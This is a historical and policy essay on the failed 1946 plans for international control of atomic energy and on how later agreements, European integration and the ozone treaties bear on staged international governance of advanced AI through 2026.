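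Scientists raised the idea of international control before anyone had a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the American project and start negotiating before an arms race began. Bohr thought the meeting had gone well, but Roosevelt left mainly thinking that Bohr might be a security risk. That September two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years, and proposed open science and international inspection. Hiroshima made the subject public, and in January 1946 the UN General Assembly voted, with no votes against, to create an Atomic Energy Commission to work out a system of control.

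### Ownership instead of inspection

The American plan came from a board of five consultants working for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the board, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, rejected the obvious design, in which countries would run their own atomic plants and inspectors would check that nobody was making bombs.

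*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the Foreign Affairs Committee of the US House of Representatives, sets out their reasons. Most of the work of making reactor fuel is also work towards a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what the owner of a plant intended. They would also have to follow the material from the mine to the finished product. That would take a very large staff, and good physicists wouldn't want to spend their careers as policemen. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to start its own secret programme.

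The consultants wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and thorium and to run the dangerous plants, including the reactors that made plutonium. A government that opened its own uranium mine would then be in violation, whatever it planned to do with the uranium. MIRI's draft agreement on AI likewise prohibits large clusters of chips outside monitored facilities, regardless of their use.

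The authority would also do research, even on weapons, so that its staff would recognise a new way of making a bomb before a government could exploit it. The consultants hoped this work would attract able people. They also hoped that a country might resent inspectors less if the inspectors could give its engineers useful advice.

The authority would have no bombs, and its plants would be on the territory of states that might seize them. The consultants therefore wanted to spread the plants among countries, so that no state would gain too much if the system collapsed. They estimated that a government that seized a plant would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. In that time the other members could go to war with conventional weapons. The authority would thus have served mainly to give warning, and like Karnofsky's imagined agency, it would have depended on governments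 to act.

### How stages came into the plan

Proceeding in stages was already official policy. In November 1945, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada had declared that the future UN commission should work by "separate stages", each building the confidence needed for the next. The Soviet Union accepted the same wording in December. In return, the Western governments agreed to tie the commission closely to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

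That November, Bush had sketched a sequence of stages for Secretary of State James Byrnes. A UN agency would first spread basic scientific information and give scientists access to one another's research. Inspections would follow, together with a gradual exchange of information about raw materials and factories. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. A month later, the State Department's version let a new stage begin before the previous one was complete, so a country could have moved on without passing the test the earlier stage was meant to provide.

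The consultants' first draft contained almost nothing about stages, except that the authority would start with a world survey of raw materials. They accepted that the change had to be orderly, but they thought writing distrust of other countries into the plan was bad tactics and preferred to let the stages emerge in the negotiations. Acheson's committee, which included Bush, Conant and General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the atomic bomb project, insisted on a section about stages. The consultants were unhappy about this but wrote the section, partly because somebody else would have written it if they had refused.

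Bush's reason was that if the United States gave up the bomb in a single step, the Soviet Union would be left the stronger military power. Americans wanted their soldiers home, and by the end of June 1946 the army was down to about 1.4 million. The Soviet Union had demobilised too, from 500 divisions to 175, but it still had far more troops in Europe than the Western powers.

This is a good argument for delay, but it is also an argument against the end state. Giving up the bomb would leave the Soviet Union stronger whether it happened after one stage or five, unless the balance of conventional forces had changed by then, and no stage in the plan dealt with armies. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the American proposal at the UN, wanted to negotiate over all weapons, but Byrnes told him this would be a serious mistake. The Soviet Union later proposed general disarmament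 itself.

Acheson also saw the first stage as a test of whether other governments were cooperating. If they weren't, the United States could stop and still have its bombs. Groves wanted a schedule detailed enough to show what position Americans would be in if somebody double-crossed them.

In the final report, the plan itself determined the order of some steps. The authority couldn't control uranium until it knew where the uranium was, and it couldn't take over a plant without the technical information needed to run it. The timing of other steps mattered mainly because it would affect whether governments accepted the plan, so the consultants left it to negotiation. This included when the United States would hand over its plants and stop making bombs. In his covering letter, Acheson conceded that production would have to stop at some stage, but reserved the decision for the American government.

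The distinction would help anyone planning to govern AI in stages, because engineers can work out much of the first schedule before governments agree on the second. In 1946, however, the American planners had left the second schedule blank, although the question that mattered most to the Soviet Union belonged in it.

### Bombs first or safeguards first

Baruch, a financier in his seventies whom Congress trusted, changed the consultants' plan before he presented it on 14 June 1946. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a rival proposal.

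| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | The authority owns and runs them, including the mines | The authority owns or manages them, but mines can stay in national or private hands under its supervision | States keep them, but may not make or use atomic weapons |
| Violations | The authority raises the alarm; no penalties specified | The Security Council punishes violators, and no country can veto the punishment | States punish violators under their own laws; the veto stays |
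| American bombs | The United States gives them up at a stage still to be negotiated | The United States disposes of them once control is working | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty |

In a speech excerpted in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a message from Evatt to Australian ministers, Baruch said that an adequate system of control, with punishments for violators, had to be in "effective operation" before the manufacture of bombs would stop and the United States would dispose of the existing ones. Gromyko wanted a treaty to ban and destroy the bombs first, and then a system to check that countries were obeying it.

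Either order would have put most of the early risk on one side. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to a survey of its uranium while the United States kept its bombs and made more. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and was being asked to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Truman later dismissed Wallace, who had embarrassed the administration by arguing publicly for more cooperation with the Soviet Union.

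Gromyko's plan had a commitment problem. The United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own, and Soviet negotiators admitted that a second agreement, on control, was not guaranteed.

One imaginable middle course was for the United States to stop making bombs when the uranium survey was finished, and to dismantle some of its stock each time the authority took over a group of plants. The Americans never offered anything so definite, saying only that the bombs should be eliminated once the safeguards in operation gave security to every participating state.

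The majority on the UN commission accepted this formula and proposed that the commission itself decide when each stage was complete. This was fair on paper, but the Soviet government would have had to let countries friendly to the United States decide when the United States must disarm. When the commission voted on its first report in December 1946, ten members were in favour and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

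Wu cites a possible reason for the vague timetable. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who had worked on arms control at the State Department, wrote that by January 1947 the United States had demobilised so far that Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left it "naked". If so, a precise timetable would have committed the government to steps it could no longer safely take. The United States gave the Soviet Union further grounds for doubt by testing an atomic bomb at Bikini in July 1946, less than a month after Baruch's speech.

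In 1947 the negotiations stalled over the destruction of atomic bombs. The Soviet Union proposed an amendment requiring countries to destroy their finished and unfinished bombs. The American delegate replied that the real danger was the nuclear fuel, because anyone who took a bomb apart and kept the fuel could build another. This was correct, but the Soviet delegate would not discuss control of the fuel apart from destruction of the bombs, and the two sides went back to arguing about which should come first. In May 1948 the commission reported that it had reached an impasse.

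### Inspectors and the veto

The two sides also disagreed about inspection, so they might have failed even if they had agreed on an order. Gromyko said at first that inspection was incompatible with national sovereignty. The Soviet Union later offered periodic inspections of declared plants, but it refused to allow permanent inspectors on its territory and proposed almost nothing about secret plants. The majority wanted inspectors to be able to go anywhere, and drafted 21 proposals on how inspections and surveys should work, including when inspectors would need a warrant.

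A warrant limits where inspectors may go, but they can still report what they see there. An inspector who could find a hidden bomb factory could also identify targets for the US Air Force. American planners were short of this information, and several American generals were arguing for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. International ownership would have avoided the need to judge intent, but it would have made this problem worse, because foreigners would have been running Soviet mines and reactors.

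The quarrel over the veto would have been easier to avoid. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and he feared that a permanent member of the Security Council would veto its own punishment. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed writing sanctions into the plan. Critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power started building bombs in defiance of the treaty, the others could go to war without the Council's permission, and a vote would not make that war less dangerous.

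The demand was also awkward for the United States, which had insisted on a veto when the UN was founded so that nobody could send American forces to war without its consent. Wu reports Bechhoefer's view that the issue let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", without arguing about how control would work. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases", and the Americans could have asked which cases it meant. Wu blames Baruch's stubbornness for this missed opportunity, but by her account he had resigned after the December 1946 vote, so his successors must share the blame.

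### Mistakes about fuel, uranium and time

The consultants thought the authority could safely let countries operate some reactors themselves if the fuel was first "denatured". This meant mixing it with another form of the same element so that it would still produce power but wouldn't readily explode. They knew that a government might remove the added material, but thought this would take a large effort that others would notice. They also warned that future discoveries might change this conclusion.

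Doubts about denaturing arose almost at once. Within two weeks of the report's publication, Groves had called together leading scientists from the bomb project to assess how much safety it offered, according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Baruch told the UN that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing. In 1972 Wu wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated the principle in practice. Zaidi and Dafoe call it a speculative fix in which the consultants had placed too much hope.

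The UN commission would have allowed countries to use denatured fuel only if the method proved reliable, so denaturing didn't cause the talks to fail. But if governments had adopted the report as the consultants wrote it, they might have distributed fuel around the world under a safeguard that didn't work. The consultants' warning would have helped only if the authority could have taken reactors back from countries that had come to depend on them. The consultants asked how it might do this but didn't answer the question.

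The plan also relied on uranium being scarce. A mining engineer on Baruch's team doubted that one body could manage every source, and prospectors later found uranium in unexpected places. By the 1950s it was too common for anyone to control all the mines, according to the Los Alamos laboratory article *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026). Plans to control AI through chips depend on a similar bottleneck.

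The most damaging mistake was overestimating how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. In 1945 Bush and Conant thought it would take three or four years, while Groves usually said twenty. It took four. A government that expects a twenty-year lead can insist on its own terms and let the other side wait, instead of deciding quickly what it would accept, as a four-year lead requires.

Groves's estimate depended partly on a secret effort by the United States and its allies to buy up the world's best uranium. Few people knew enough to challenge him. Secrecy also hid how weak the American position was. A war plan of January 1946 assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked the following year to learn how few there were. So American officials were deciding when to give up their bombs without knowing how many they had or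 how long their monopoly would last.

### Could better diplomacy have saved it?

Wu thinks the American planners concentrated on what would work and hardly considered what the Soviet Union could accept. She suggests they should have started from the technical and political requirements of both sides and looked for common ground. But she had little evidence of Soviet thinking, and she acknowledges that nobody can say whether a different approach would have changed the result.

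Zaidi and Dafoe are more pessimistic and call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Any sequence of stages would have favoured one side, and inspection threatened the Soviet Union. Many American officials also valued the bomb too highly to give it up, and Stalin was fully committed to building one after August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* fit this account. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable.

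On this evidence, a better timetable would probably not have produced an agreement in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal military power on both sides, or leaders who worried much more about an arms race. A precise American offer would still have been worth making, because it would have shown whether the timing of disarmament was the Soviet Union's real objection.

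The more encouraging lesson is that a radical plan can become official policy very quickly. Before the war, hardly anyone would have taken seriously a proposal for an international body to own every uranium mine. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the change to fear of the bomb, the recent experience of a terrible war, the founding of new international institutions, and the prestige of the atomic scientists. People preparing ambitious plans for AI governance can reasonably hope for a similar opportunity.

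But official adoption didn't mean that officials wanted the plan to succeed. Byrnes had set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy in the State Department and away from Congress. Baruch preferred no agreement to one that required substantial compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946, about when Baruch presented the plan publicly, the American government had given up hope and was negotiating only for propaganda. The Soviet Union also wanted propaganda, as well as any information it could get about the American programme. A government's endorsement of a global authority is therefore weak evidence that it would accept one. Its commitment to the step that requires the greatest sacrifice would be better evidence.

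Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing too much from a single case, because one large shock could have changed its outcome. They recommend giving more weight to how officials formed beliefs and made decisions than to the failure of the talks. The same caution applies to their own verdict, since the talks cannot be rerun to test whether their failure was overdetermined. They also had to rely mostly on American history, because historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

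Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences between atomic energy and AI, most of which make AI harder to control. Governments ran the early atomic programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI and sell it all over the world. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than a training run. Everyone had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, while the danger of an AI accident may be hard to recognise until one happens. A country that can retaliate after any attack also gains less from adding nuclear weapons, which gives rivals a natural point at which to stop, and Zaidi and Dafoe see no such point in AI.

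Some differences from 1946 are more hopeful. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about one another than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1946, and that their interests were less opposed. But the country with the lead in 2026 has rejected the idea of an international authority, which the leading country in 1946 had at least proposed.

### The weaker agreements that followed

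In 1953 President Eisenhower offered a smaller bargain, Atoms for Peace, in which the United States would share some of its nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to build weapons. This led in 1957 to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Summerscales describes as a weaker version of the authority proposed in 1946. The agency inspects nuclear plants but doesn't own them. The consultants had imagined inspectors who were also leading researchers, but by 1972 the agency's inspectors were mainly specialists in accounting for nuclear material.

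In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could still test underground, so the treaty reduced fallout without ending the development of new weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Five countries could keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate on disarmament.

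One of these steps did prepare for another, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on inspectors from an agency that already existed. But the steps led to a different end state, in which a few countries have nuclear weapons and the rest do not. No government transferred its mines or reactors to an international owner, and by the mid-1980s the world had well over 50,000 nuclear weapons.

Atoms for Peace led away from the original aim. It helped put reactors in national hands, which the consultants had considered dangerous without reliable denaturing. Summerscales names France, India and Pakistan among the countries that received help for peaceful purposes and later built weapons. Inspectors also had to consider what a government intended to do with a plant it was allowed to have, a question that international ownership was meant to avoid.

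The later agreements were substitutes for the 1946 plan, but they didn't cause its failure, since the UN had suspended the talks eight years before the International Atomic Energy Agency opened. They also reused some of the plan's ideas about safeguards. The dispute over inspectors on Soviet soil persisted for decades. It eased when satellites, seismic stations and air sampling let governments check an agreement from a distance, without having to trust each other's inspectors.

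## Whether small agreements grow into strong authority

The nuclear agreements of the 1950s and 1960s never grew into the authority that American planners had proposed in 1946, but other modest agreements have grown a great deal. A community that regulated coal and steel in six European countries became a union with its own parliament, courts and currency. A convention on the ozone layer that required almost nothing of its members led, within five years, to an agreement to stop making the main chemicals that damage it. People who want to reach an AI authority in stages are hoping for similar growth, so it matters why these agreements grew.

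### Cooperation that spreads

In *A Working Peace System* (1943), the political scientist David Mitrany advised against drafting a constitution for the world. He thought governments would refuse to surrender their sovereignty all at once but might hand over one practical task at a time, such as managing air traffic or fighting epidemics. Each task would have its own agency, with whatever members and powers the work required. One of his models was the Tennessee Valley Authority, which managed a river basin across seven American states without any change to the U.S. Constitution. Mitrany expected that as such agencies multiplied, people would come to rely on them and governments would have more to lose from war. Scholars call this view *functionalism*.

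Mitrany didn't fully explain why one agency should lead to another. Ernst Haas offered an explanation in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community's first years. He described *spillover*, in which cooperation on one task creates pressure to cooperate on the next. For example, once six countries had a common market in steel, railways that charged more to carry foreign steel undermined it, so the Community's officials had a reason to regulate freight rates. Companies and trade unions also began to lobby the new officials, in addition to their own governments. They could support the next step out of self-interest, without believing in a united Europe.

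Something similar could happen with AI. Governments that share incident reports will soon need a common definition of an incident, then common tests, and perhaps a list of laboratories qualified to run them. But a government could take all these steps without accepting any limit on its own AI projects. Haas later lost confidence in the theory. In 1965 President Charles de Gaulle withdrew France's ministers from the European Community's main decision-making body for about seven months, partly to stop it from deciding more questions by majority vote. In 1975 Haas published *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*.

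Alexander Wendt made a much bolder claim in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003). He argued that people and states want others to recognise them as equals, and that those denied recognition will eventually fight for it. As weapons improve, these fights become more destructive, which pushes states towards closer association. Wendt described five stages: a system of states, a society of states, a world society, collective security and a world state. He argued that each of the first four is unstable because somebody still lacks secure recognition. He guessed that a world state might take a century or two.

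Even if Wendt's theory is right, it is little help to someone planning for transformative AI, because it allows for long reversals and doesn't identify the next step. It also assumes that people who are denied recognition can keep resisting. If a despot with obedient AI systems could prevent them from resisting, the process would stop well short of Wendt's final stage.

### Community before government

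The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought that a community has to exist before it can have a government. His essay *The Illusion of World Government* (1949) responded to people who argued that the atomic bomb had made a world government necessary. Niebuhr replied that needing a government doesn't make people able to create one. He argued that most people obey the law because they already belong to a community with shared habits and loyalties, and that a police force can deal with a few lawbreakers but not with half the population. Even the American constitution of 1787, which set out to form "a more perfect union", built on a union that already existed.

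Niebuhr found some ties between the world's peoples, including trade, a sense of moral obligation and the fear of mutual destruction, but he thought them too weak. He knew of no peoples who had formed a community because they feared each other, though many had done so because they feared a common enemy.

The same warning about AI can make governments afraid of each other, of the technology itself, or of both. Chinese officials may worry about what the United States would do with superintelligence. If officials in both countries worry about a system that nobody can control, they have something closer to a common enemy.

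Niebuhr's argument is weaker against an agency with a narrow job, since states that share few loyalties still let foreign inspectors count their nuclear material. But a body that can close a laboratory against its owner's wishes, backed by force, is much more like the government he had in mind. Haas's argument may therefore fit the early steps of a staged route, and Niebuhr's the last ones.

### A steel community but no army

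In the 1951 Treaty of Paris, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg put their coal and steel industries under a High Authority that could make binding decisions and fine companies. The two main parties, France and West Germany, both benefited immediately. France gained some assurance about the industries that had armed Germany, and West Germany escaped Allied controls and joined as an equal. The United States encouraged both countries.

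A year later the same six governments signed a treaty to create a European Defence Community, with a common army that would include German soldiers. France had proposed it, but in August 1954 the French National Assembly voted 319 to 264 to set the treaty aside. By then Stalin was dead and the Korean War was over, so the army seemed less urgent. Many deputies also disliked giving up control of French forces more than they feared the Soviet Union. West Germany joined NATO instead.

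The two treaties are useful to compare because they had the same members and similar designs, and were drafted in nearly the same years. Pooling its army might have left France unable to defend itself, while pooling steel did not. The six members went on to create a common market in 1957, and European institutions later gained powers over competition, farming, the environment and money. The six also created Euratom, a community for civilian nuclear energy, which some supporters of integration had expected to matter more than the common market. Euratom remained small, partly because France kept its weapons programme outside it. The European Union still has no common army seventy years after the vote in the Assembly.

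Advanced AI is a commercial product like steel and a source of military power like an army. Companies sell it to hospitals and banks, and armed forces want the same models. Judging by the European evidence, agreements about testing and product standards could spread fairly easily, but governments would hold on to the systems they thought decisive in war, which are the ones an AI authority would most need to control.

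Europe is also an unusually successful case. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda founded the East African Community in 1967 and shared railways, harbours, an airline and a postal service through it. They quarrelled over money and politics, and the community collapsed in 1977, even though, by Mitrany's reasoning, the shared services should have drawn them together.

### Advancing through failure

Haas expected integration to spread fairly smoothly. *Failing Forward?* (2016), an article about the euro crisis by Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier, argues that it advances through repeated crises. Governments have to agree on each European reform, so they settle for what the most reluctant of them will accept. The resulting institution is incomplete and eventually fails. In the crisis that follows, abandoning it looks worse than repairing it, so governments agree to another incomplete reform.

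The euro fits this pattern well. In 1999 its founders created a common currency and a central bank but left each country to supervise its own banks. When the debt crisis came, governments set up a permanent rescue fund and let the European Central Bank supervise the largest banks, though they still did not agree on common insurance for deposits. But the Greek economy shrank by about a quarter, and many voters came to blame the institutions that the crisis had strengthened.

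Crises don't always have this effect. Frank Schimmelfennig (2018) compared the euro crisis with the arrival of more than a million refugees and other migrants in 2015, which exposed similar gaps in Europe's system of open borders. In the migration crisis, governments brought back border checks and failed to agree on how to share out asylum seekers. Schimmelfennig argues that the outcomes differed because leaving the euro would have been ruinous, whereas closing a border did fairly little damage, and because the European Central Bank could act on its own, while no border agency had comparable powers.

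AI governance lacks both conditions. A government that disliked an AI agreement could leave it with little immediate harm to itself, and no international body has the money or legal powers to act alone in an emergency. The break-ins of 2026 could not lead governments to strengthen a half-built AI inspectorate, because none existed. To benefit from this mechanism, reformers need to create an institution that members would find painful to leave.

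### How the ozone agreements grew

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to little more than doing research and sharing the results. Two months later British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 the deadline for rich countries was brought forward from 2000 to 1996. Every UN member eventually joined the protocol.

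The protocol was easy to tighten. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can lower the limit on a chemical the protocol already covers, and the new limit binds everyone without further ratification. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that each country must accept. Governments also gave poor countries an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members.

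Governments used much the same sequence for climate change, adopting a framework convention in 1992 and a protocol with targets in Kyoto five years later, but the United States never ratified the protocol and emissions kept rising. Good design was therefore not enough on its own. Several other conditions had helped with ozone, and AI has only some of them.

| What helped the ozone agreements | AI in late 2026 |
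|---|---|
| A few companies made most of the chemicals | A few companies make the most advanced chips and models |
| Manufacturers expected to sell substitutes | A government that fears a rival's AI has no substitute for its own |
| The United States, the largest producer, pressed for limits | The United States rejects global control |
| Scientists could measure the chemicals in the air | Nobody can detect a secret training run so easily |
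| Outsiders lost access to trade | Governments could withhold chips or markets, but have not agreed to |
| The parties could tighten limits by vote | No international AI agreement sets limits to tighten |

Detection kept working even when people cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. They later used air samples to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. The scientists could trace the emissions without entering a factory, but an inspector looking for a hidden AI project might have to search the building.

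The trade rule is the one AI reformers could copy soonest. President Emmanuel Macron of France has argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to get access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). If the European Union did this, companies that refused to make what is now a voluntary promise would lose access to its market. But it would need rules specific enough for a court to decide whether a company had broken them, and the Paris Call doesn't have many.

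### When a weak body gets in the way

A small agreement can also take the place of a larger one. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, environmental and weapons agreements to compare one central AI body with a patchwork of smaller ones. They mainly warn against a central institution that neither works nor collapses. Governments could cite it as a reason to reject better proposals, and a public failure could discredit later, wiser ones. They think an inadequate structure that nobody can change could be worse than no central structure.

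They still find good reasons to want a central institution. The World Trade Organization is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. A single forum is also cheaper to attend, which matters to poor countries and campaign groups. Agreements may also work against each other when nobody has authority over all of them. The Montreal Protocol, for example, encouraged manufacturers to replace CFCs with chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and governments didn't agree to phase those down until 2016.

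Central institutions are slow to build and give lobbyists one convenient target. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26 per cent cut in tariffs in 1947, while 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut in the round that began in 1986. A powerful body also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a vote in the Senate, but the United States later withdrew.

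With a patchwork of agreements, governments can choose the forum that suits them. Rich countries moved negotiations over intellectual property from one UN body to another and then into the World Trade Organization, where they got the rules they wanted. Campaigners against landmines also left a deadlocked forum and won a ban in another. Smaller bodies may also combine, as trade agreements did in the World Trade Organization, but that took decades.

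These examples make each danger plausible, but they can't show how often weak institutions block strong ones, because Cihon and colleagues chose them to illustrate arguments. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, provides some experimental evidence on one possible mechanism. People became less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a mild policy that signed households up for green energy by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers made clear how little the mild policy would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. This suggests that supporters of a small AI agreement should be frank about its limits, although the participants weren't negotiating a treaty.

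A weak agreement may be worth accepting even if it makes a strong one less likely. Suppose a strong AI agreement would prevent 60 units of harm and has a 20 per cent chance of passing, so its expected value is 12 units. A weak agreement available now would prevent 5 units unless the strong one replaced it. Accepting the weak agreement is worthwhile as long as the strong one's chance of passing stays above about 13 per cent. If the weak agreement would prevent no harm, any reduction in that chance makes accepting it a net loss. Cihon and colleagues suggest expiry clauses and regular renegotiation, which would at least force members to consider whether an institution was still effective.

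### The record on AI since 2023

Governments and companies have created many AI initiatives but no central authority. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) calls the result a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping arrangements without a clear hierarchy. According to an inventory cited in the paper, international organisations launched 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021, slightly more than national authorities did. The inventory counts declarations and treaties equally, so it measures the amount of activity rather than the strength of the initiatives. The table covers the main efforts to deal with the most capable systems.

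| Effort | Who joined | What binds them | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, from 2023 | 28 countries and the EU at first, including the United States and China | Nothing | Less focus on safety in 2025, then a partial return |
| Network of national safety institutes, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at the start, without China | Nothing; companies mostly give access voluntarily | More shared testing, but a less certain mandate |
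| UN scientific panel and dialogue, 2025 | Open to all UN members; 40 experts on the panel | Nothing | From a proposal to working bodies in two years |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The two governments | Political promises | New |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | Voluntary pledges | Gained deadlines |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six governments and ten companies at first | Voluntary pledges | Gained members |
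| Guterres's framework, November 2026 | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Target of one year |

The first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, brought governments, AI companies and researchers together to discuss reducing AI's risks through coordinated action, as UNRIC's *Secretary-General* describes. In the summit's declaration, the United States and China both acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the next year, sixteen companies went further by promising to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those levels. Each company set its own levels and judged its own compliance, but all of them had still promised to stop under some conditions.

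The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, put less emphasis on safety. Its organisers called it an "action" summit, and China signed the final statement while the United States and Britain refused. The 2026 summit in India was an "impact" summit and, according to UN India, the first in the global South. The wider participation was a gain, since people in those countries will also live with the consequences of AI. But the summits did not turn the Seoul promises into common limits or give anyone the job of checking them.

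The national AI safety institutes have lasted better. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley meeting, and in November 2024 a group of governments formed a network to compare methods. Both countries later dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, and the network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The change of name does not necessarily mean weaker work, and the British institute has become one of the most capable government testers. But the institutes have no international power to stop a release, and China is outside the network.

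Haas would probably have seen these institutes as a promising start, because their staff meet regularly and have practical reasons to agree on methods. If a government accepted test results from another country's institute, companies might prefer one common test to ten different ones. This is the most plausible path for spillover in AI, though it leads first to common standards and only much later, if ever, to common enforcement.

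### What the UN has built

The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue by a resolution in August 2025, as a UN report had recommended the year before. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called them "building blocks of a new architecture", according to Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that by June 2026 the panel was warning that AI could cause catastrophic harm and was advancing faster than governments could adapt. The first dialogue met in Geneva the following month. Its organisers did not intend it to produce a treaty, according to GDN Online.

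These bodies resemble the Vienna Convention more than the Montreal Protocol. They can collect evidence and bring countries into the discussion, which are useful first steps. According to allAfrica, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. The number of leaders raising concerns about AI at the General Assembly's main annual meeting also rose from three in 2017 to 135 in 2026, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

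Guterres openly wants the bodies to lead to something stronger. He told the Security Council in November that countries must use them to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems, Xinhua reports. The day before, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he had called for a framework that would include shared safety measures and common approaches to testing. The summit's own Call to Action mostly asked for investment in poorer countries' ability to use and test AI, and participants proposed regional pools of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

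Whether the framework leads to strong authority depends heavily on whether anyone carries it forward. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, one month into the year he gave governments. The formal appeal from Bridgetown was for member states to begin discussions, which they could do without reaching any agreement. Ozone negotiators took two and a half years to get from a convention to a protocol, even with the leading producer pushing for limits.

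### From Helsinki to Paris

Some governments have already asked for an institution with more power. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked for mandatory testing before companies release models, and for UN members to explore a body that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reached certain levels of capability. The first list of countries included Germany, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain or France.

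The Paris Call followed seven weeks later. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first six governments to sign, and representatives of five of them had signed the September appeal. The Paris text praises that appeal but doesn't repeat its request for an institution. Its signatories agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help with reporting incidents. Bringing in companies and more reluctant governments widened participation but weakened the commitments, as Cihon and colleagues would have predicted.

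The pledges still include some specific commitments. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training, and policymakers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories would also publish evaluation results in a standard format so that other countries could compare them. But developers agreed to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and they will often judge for themselves what is appropriate.

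By the next day the list had grown to include Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), whose version of the text also added verification to the areas needing immediate results. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Britain wants to take international AI standards in 2027 to the G20, which includes the United States and China, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

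### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

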